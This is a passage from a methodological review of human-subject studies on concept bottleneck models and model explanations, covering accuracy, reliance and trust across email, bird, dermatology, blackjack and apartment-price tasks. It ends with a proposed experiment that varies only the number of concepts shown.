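| Accuracy on items with at least one change | 82% | 88% |
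| Accuracy on items with no change | 83% | 79% |
| People who never changed a concept | 31 of 87 | 30 of 86 |

People mostly changed the right concepts, but they left at least two thirds of the model's concept errors uncorrected. They probably made some changes without meaning to test the model, because the instructions asked them to correct the boxes even when they agreed with the class.

Changing concepts was associated with higher accuracy for birds (p < 0.001) but not for emails. Bogani and colleagues attribute the difference to how familiar the task was and how clear the concepts were. Their supplement also contains a simpler explanation, which is that correcting the email model's concepts could barely improve its accuracy over the test set as a whole. With the dataset's true concept values, the email model's accuracy would rise only from 92% to 93%, while the bird model's would rise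 from 81% to 100%.

The email model was accurate despite poor concept detection. It found only 7% of the requests to open an attachment and 24% of the requests for a reply. One bird concept was misnamed. The model learned it as "brown crown" from CUB's labels, but participants saw it as "crested head", with a definition that mentioned a small tuft of feathers. Some apparent detection errors may therefore have been naming errors, and a user who corrected "crested head" was changing the score for "brown crown".

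About a third of people never changed a concept. When Bogani and colleagues left them out of the bird study's results, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the class (p = 0.049). On birds that the model got wrong, the group's accuracy rose from 60% to 65%.

The groups in this comparison are no longer random, because people chose whether to use the boxes, and those who did may have been more careful in general. The class-only group still includes its least engaged people. Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection can't explain everything, since the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement with emails.

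Their own tables weaken this reply. For emails, leaving out the same kind of people raised the odds ratio for a right answer, relative to the class-only group, from 1.15 to 1.41. For birds, it rose from 1.39 to 1.89. The email result wasn't significant, but the shift was in the same direction and about two thirds as large on a logarithmic scale. The safest estimate of the benefit of changeable concepts includes everyone who had them. For birds, this gives 83% against 79%, which is not a significant difference.

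### Stated trust and wrong concepts

After the task, the supported groups rated eight statements about the system, such as "I am wary of the system", on a seven-point scale. Their average rating did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.19 for emails, p = 0.08 for birds). When people who never changed a concept were excluded, the groups differed significantly on one statement, "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user". For emails, the median rating was 3.5 among people who had changed concepts and 4 among those who saw only the class. For birds, the medians were 4 and 5.

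Bogani and colleagues suggest that working with the concepts partly undermined trust. Alternatively, people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to change concepts. Either way, the lower ratings were less accurate, because the model was right on 80% of the items and unsupported novices were right on 73% to 76%. People who found errors in the concepts may have inferred too much from them about the classes.

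Confidence differs from trust in the system because it concerns a person's own answer. For emails, confidence was the same in all four groups. For birds, median confidence was 4 out of 6 with changeable concepts and 3 without support (p = 0.025).

The supplement also has an exploratory analysis of whether wrong concepts make people reject a correct class. Two researchers labelled the concepts in each item by hand. They agreed on 90% of labels for birds but only 74% for emails, so they analysed only the birds. They then took the cases in which the model predicted the correct species and counted the wrong concepts displayed, which ranged from zero to two.

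Among people who couldn't change the concepts, each wrong concept multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.72. Someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would be right about 87% of the time with one wrong concept and 82% with two. Among people who could change concepts, the factor was 1.21. (The text of the supplement has 1.12, but the confidence interval in its table fits 1.21.)

The two factors differed significantly from each other (p = 0.042), but neither differed significantly from 1, the value for no effect. The data are therefore consistent with wrong concepts causing under-reliance and a chance to correct them preventing it, but are too weak to establish either claim. This behavioural measure was necessary because the questionnaire didn't distinguish trust in the concepts from trust in the class.

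### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Furby and colleagues also measured agreement with the model in their dermatology and blackjack experiments. The 12 dermatology experts each diagnosed ten pictures as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The CBM scored 22 clinical concepts and was right on seven of the ten pictures. All participants could change concept scores with sliders, and half also got saliency maps.

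Seven of the 12 experts used the sliders, on 32 of the 120 pictures in total. The experts agreed with the model's original diagnosis 82% of the time when they left the concepts alone and 66% of the time when they changed a concept (p = 0.03). Furby and colleagues note that 66% is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%, and conclude that changing concepts helps people match their trust to that accuracy.

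This doesn't follow, as the random follower in the first table shows. Experts may also have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the diagnosis. Their accuracy was nearly the same whether they had used the sliders (78.6%) or not (78.0%). The p-value is probably also too low, because the standard errors were calculated as if the 120 judgements were independent, but only 12 people made them. Experts with saliency maps were right 82% of the time and those without 75%, but with only six people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

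The 104 blackjack players were split into eight groups of 13, one for each combination of two models and four kinds of support. One model was 99% accurate, and the other, which had learned aces and sevens from a different card design, was 81% accurate. Accuracy is the share of moves that were the best choice according to a strategy guide, regardless of the game's outcome. The table compares players who saw only the suggested move with those who also saw the concepts, such as the total of their cards.

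| Players saw | Agreement, accurate model | Accuracy, accurate model | Agreement, weaker model | Accuracy, weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move only | 79.8% | 84.6% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Concepts raised agreement (p = 0.036) and accuracy (p = 0.042) across the two models, but this evidence is encouraging rather than strong. Both tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.07 and 0.08. Furby and colleagues also ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, which further weakens the result.

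The effect of the sliders is even less clear. Agreement with the model's original suggestion was 77% whether or not players had changed concepts. Furby and colleagues report 87% agreement when players had changed concepts, but that figure counts agreement with any suggestion the model made, before or after the changes. A player who moved the sliders until the model suggested the player's own preferred move would therefore count as agreeing with it.

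With the weaker model and no saliency maps, players who used the sliders were right 84% of the time, compared with 76% for those who didn't. With the accurate model, slider users were right 84% of the time and non-users 87%. Overall, slider users were not significantly more accurate, and as in the sparrow study, players chose whether to use the sliders.

Everyone's first game was the only measure of unaided play. Players got 74% of moves right in that game and 84% once the model was on, but practice could explain some of the rise. Ratings of the explanations were also uninformative, because with the accurate model, players who had seen no explanation gave an average of 0.74 out of 1, close to the 0.78 from players who saw concepts.

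### Fitting the results together

In all four comparisons, people who saw concepts and the class were more accurate than people who saw the class alone, by 2 points for emails, 3 for birds, and 6 and 3 for the two blackjack models. Most of these differences are not significant on their own, but their consistency suggests a small real benefit. The teaching effect may explain some of this benefit, at least for birds.

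Concepts increased agreement with the model among blackjack players but did not increase stated trust among people sorting emails and birds. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because someone can follow advice more often without thinking more highly of the adviser, especially when the concepts make the reason for a right answer easy to check. Belief in single predictions seems to depend on whether the visible concepts are right. The Clarity study suggests this, and the analysis of wrong concepts in the sparrow study provides weak additional evidence.

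This way of judging a model is sensible but unreliable. Wrong concepts are some evidence of a wrong class, but the email model missed most requests to open an attachment and was still right 92% of the time. Correct concepts can also make a wrong class seem right. For example, a model may correctly report that a sparrow has a white throat and a striped chest, but misclassify it because of an error in a third concept that the user can't judge.

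Other kinds of explanation often lead to over-reliance too. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with AI advice. Explanations made people follow the advice more but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved decisions, but explanations gave no further improvement over the prediction alone.

Corrections seem to help when people know the concept values better than the model does and the class depends on those values. Furby and colleagues cite a system that recommends documents based on a profile of the user's interests. Users' edits to their profiles improved the recommendations by 20% to 47%. People know their own interests best. They can judge fairly well whether a sparrow's chest is striped, but less well whether an email has an "operational tone". In the dermatology experiment, people's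 corrections also made the concepts more accurate but did not improve the model's diagnoses.

### An experiment that varied only the number of features

None of these CBM studies varies only the number of concepts. Bogani and colleagues always used six, and the models in the Clarity study also differed in accuracy and precision. The closest study is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Its linear models predicted apartment prices from either two or eight features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms.

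People saw the model either with its weights or as a black box. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose the apartments so that both models gave the same rounded price for each one, and only the presentation of the model differed between groups.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people each reviewed 12 apartments. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were far too high.

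People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow it significantly more than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following the model would have helped, since its estimates were better than people's own. Visible weights also made people worse at correcting the two bad prices. A second experiment with lower prices gave much the same results.

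Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that visible weights overloaded people with information. In the third experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model, and those with visible weights then corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note that the last apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of visible weights almost disappeared. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's output, following it and estimating prices. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence, but it favours short explanations.

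The results may not carry over fully to CBMs. A price model uses known facts such as floor area, while a CBM predicts concepts such as a striped chest and can be wrong, so users have to check each concept against the picture. A long list of concepts could therefore be more of a burden than a long list of facts in a price model, but it could also expose more errors.

### A design that varies sparsity alone

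The same approach would work for a CBM that separates two similar bird species. The builder trains one concept predictor, freezes it, and fits three final layers that use 5, 10 and 20 concepts. Each layer is fitted separately because hiding part of a longer list would misdescribe the model.

The builder next chooses 40 photographs on which all three versions output the same species with similar class probabilities. Thirty of these outputs should be right and ten wrong, with both species equally common in each set. The builder labels every concept by hand and picks photographs so that, on average, 80% of the displayed concepts are correct in every version. Longer lists therefore still contain more errors, with one error among 5 concepts and four among 20. An extra group shown 20 concepts with only one error would show whether people react to the share of wrong concepts or to their number.

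The experimenter assigns people at random to one of six groups: no support, the class only, the three lengths of explanation, and the extra group. All of them receive the same illustrated guide to all the marks, so that no group learns more about birds than another. For each photograph:

1. The participant names the species without help.
2. The model's class appears, with its concepts in the groups that get them.
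3. The participant says how likely it is, from 0% to 100%, that the model is right.
4. The participant gives a final answer.

People without support skip the middle two steps. The first answer shows who changed their mind because of the model. But answering first may make people look more carefully, as it seems to have done with the apartments. Half of each group should therefore go straight to the model's output. A questionnaire at the end measures stated trust, with separate questions about the concepts and the classes.

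The main result is how much more often people follow the model when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose people shown 5 concepts follow 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, and people shown 20 concepts follow 95% and 65%. The difference is 50 points with 5 concepts and 30 points with 20, though the two groups' overall accuracies are almost the same, at 82.5% and 80%. If people vary about as much as in the prediction test, detecting a ten-point change in how often they follow wrong outputs again takes roughly 100 people per group.

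Letting people change the concepts should be tested in a separate experiment, because people shown 20 concepts have more to change than people shown five. The main comparison should include everyone who could change concepts, whether or not they did. To measure the effect of the corrections themselves, the experimenter can ask each person to check and correct the concepts on a random half of the photographs, then compare photographs with and without the request. This comparison doesn't depend on who chooses to make corrections.
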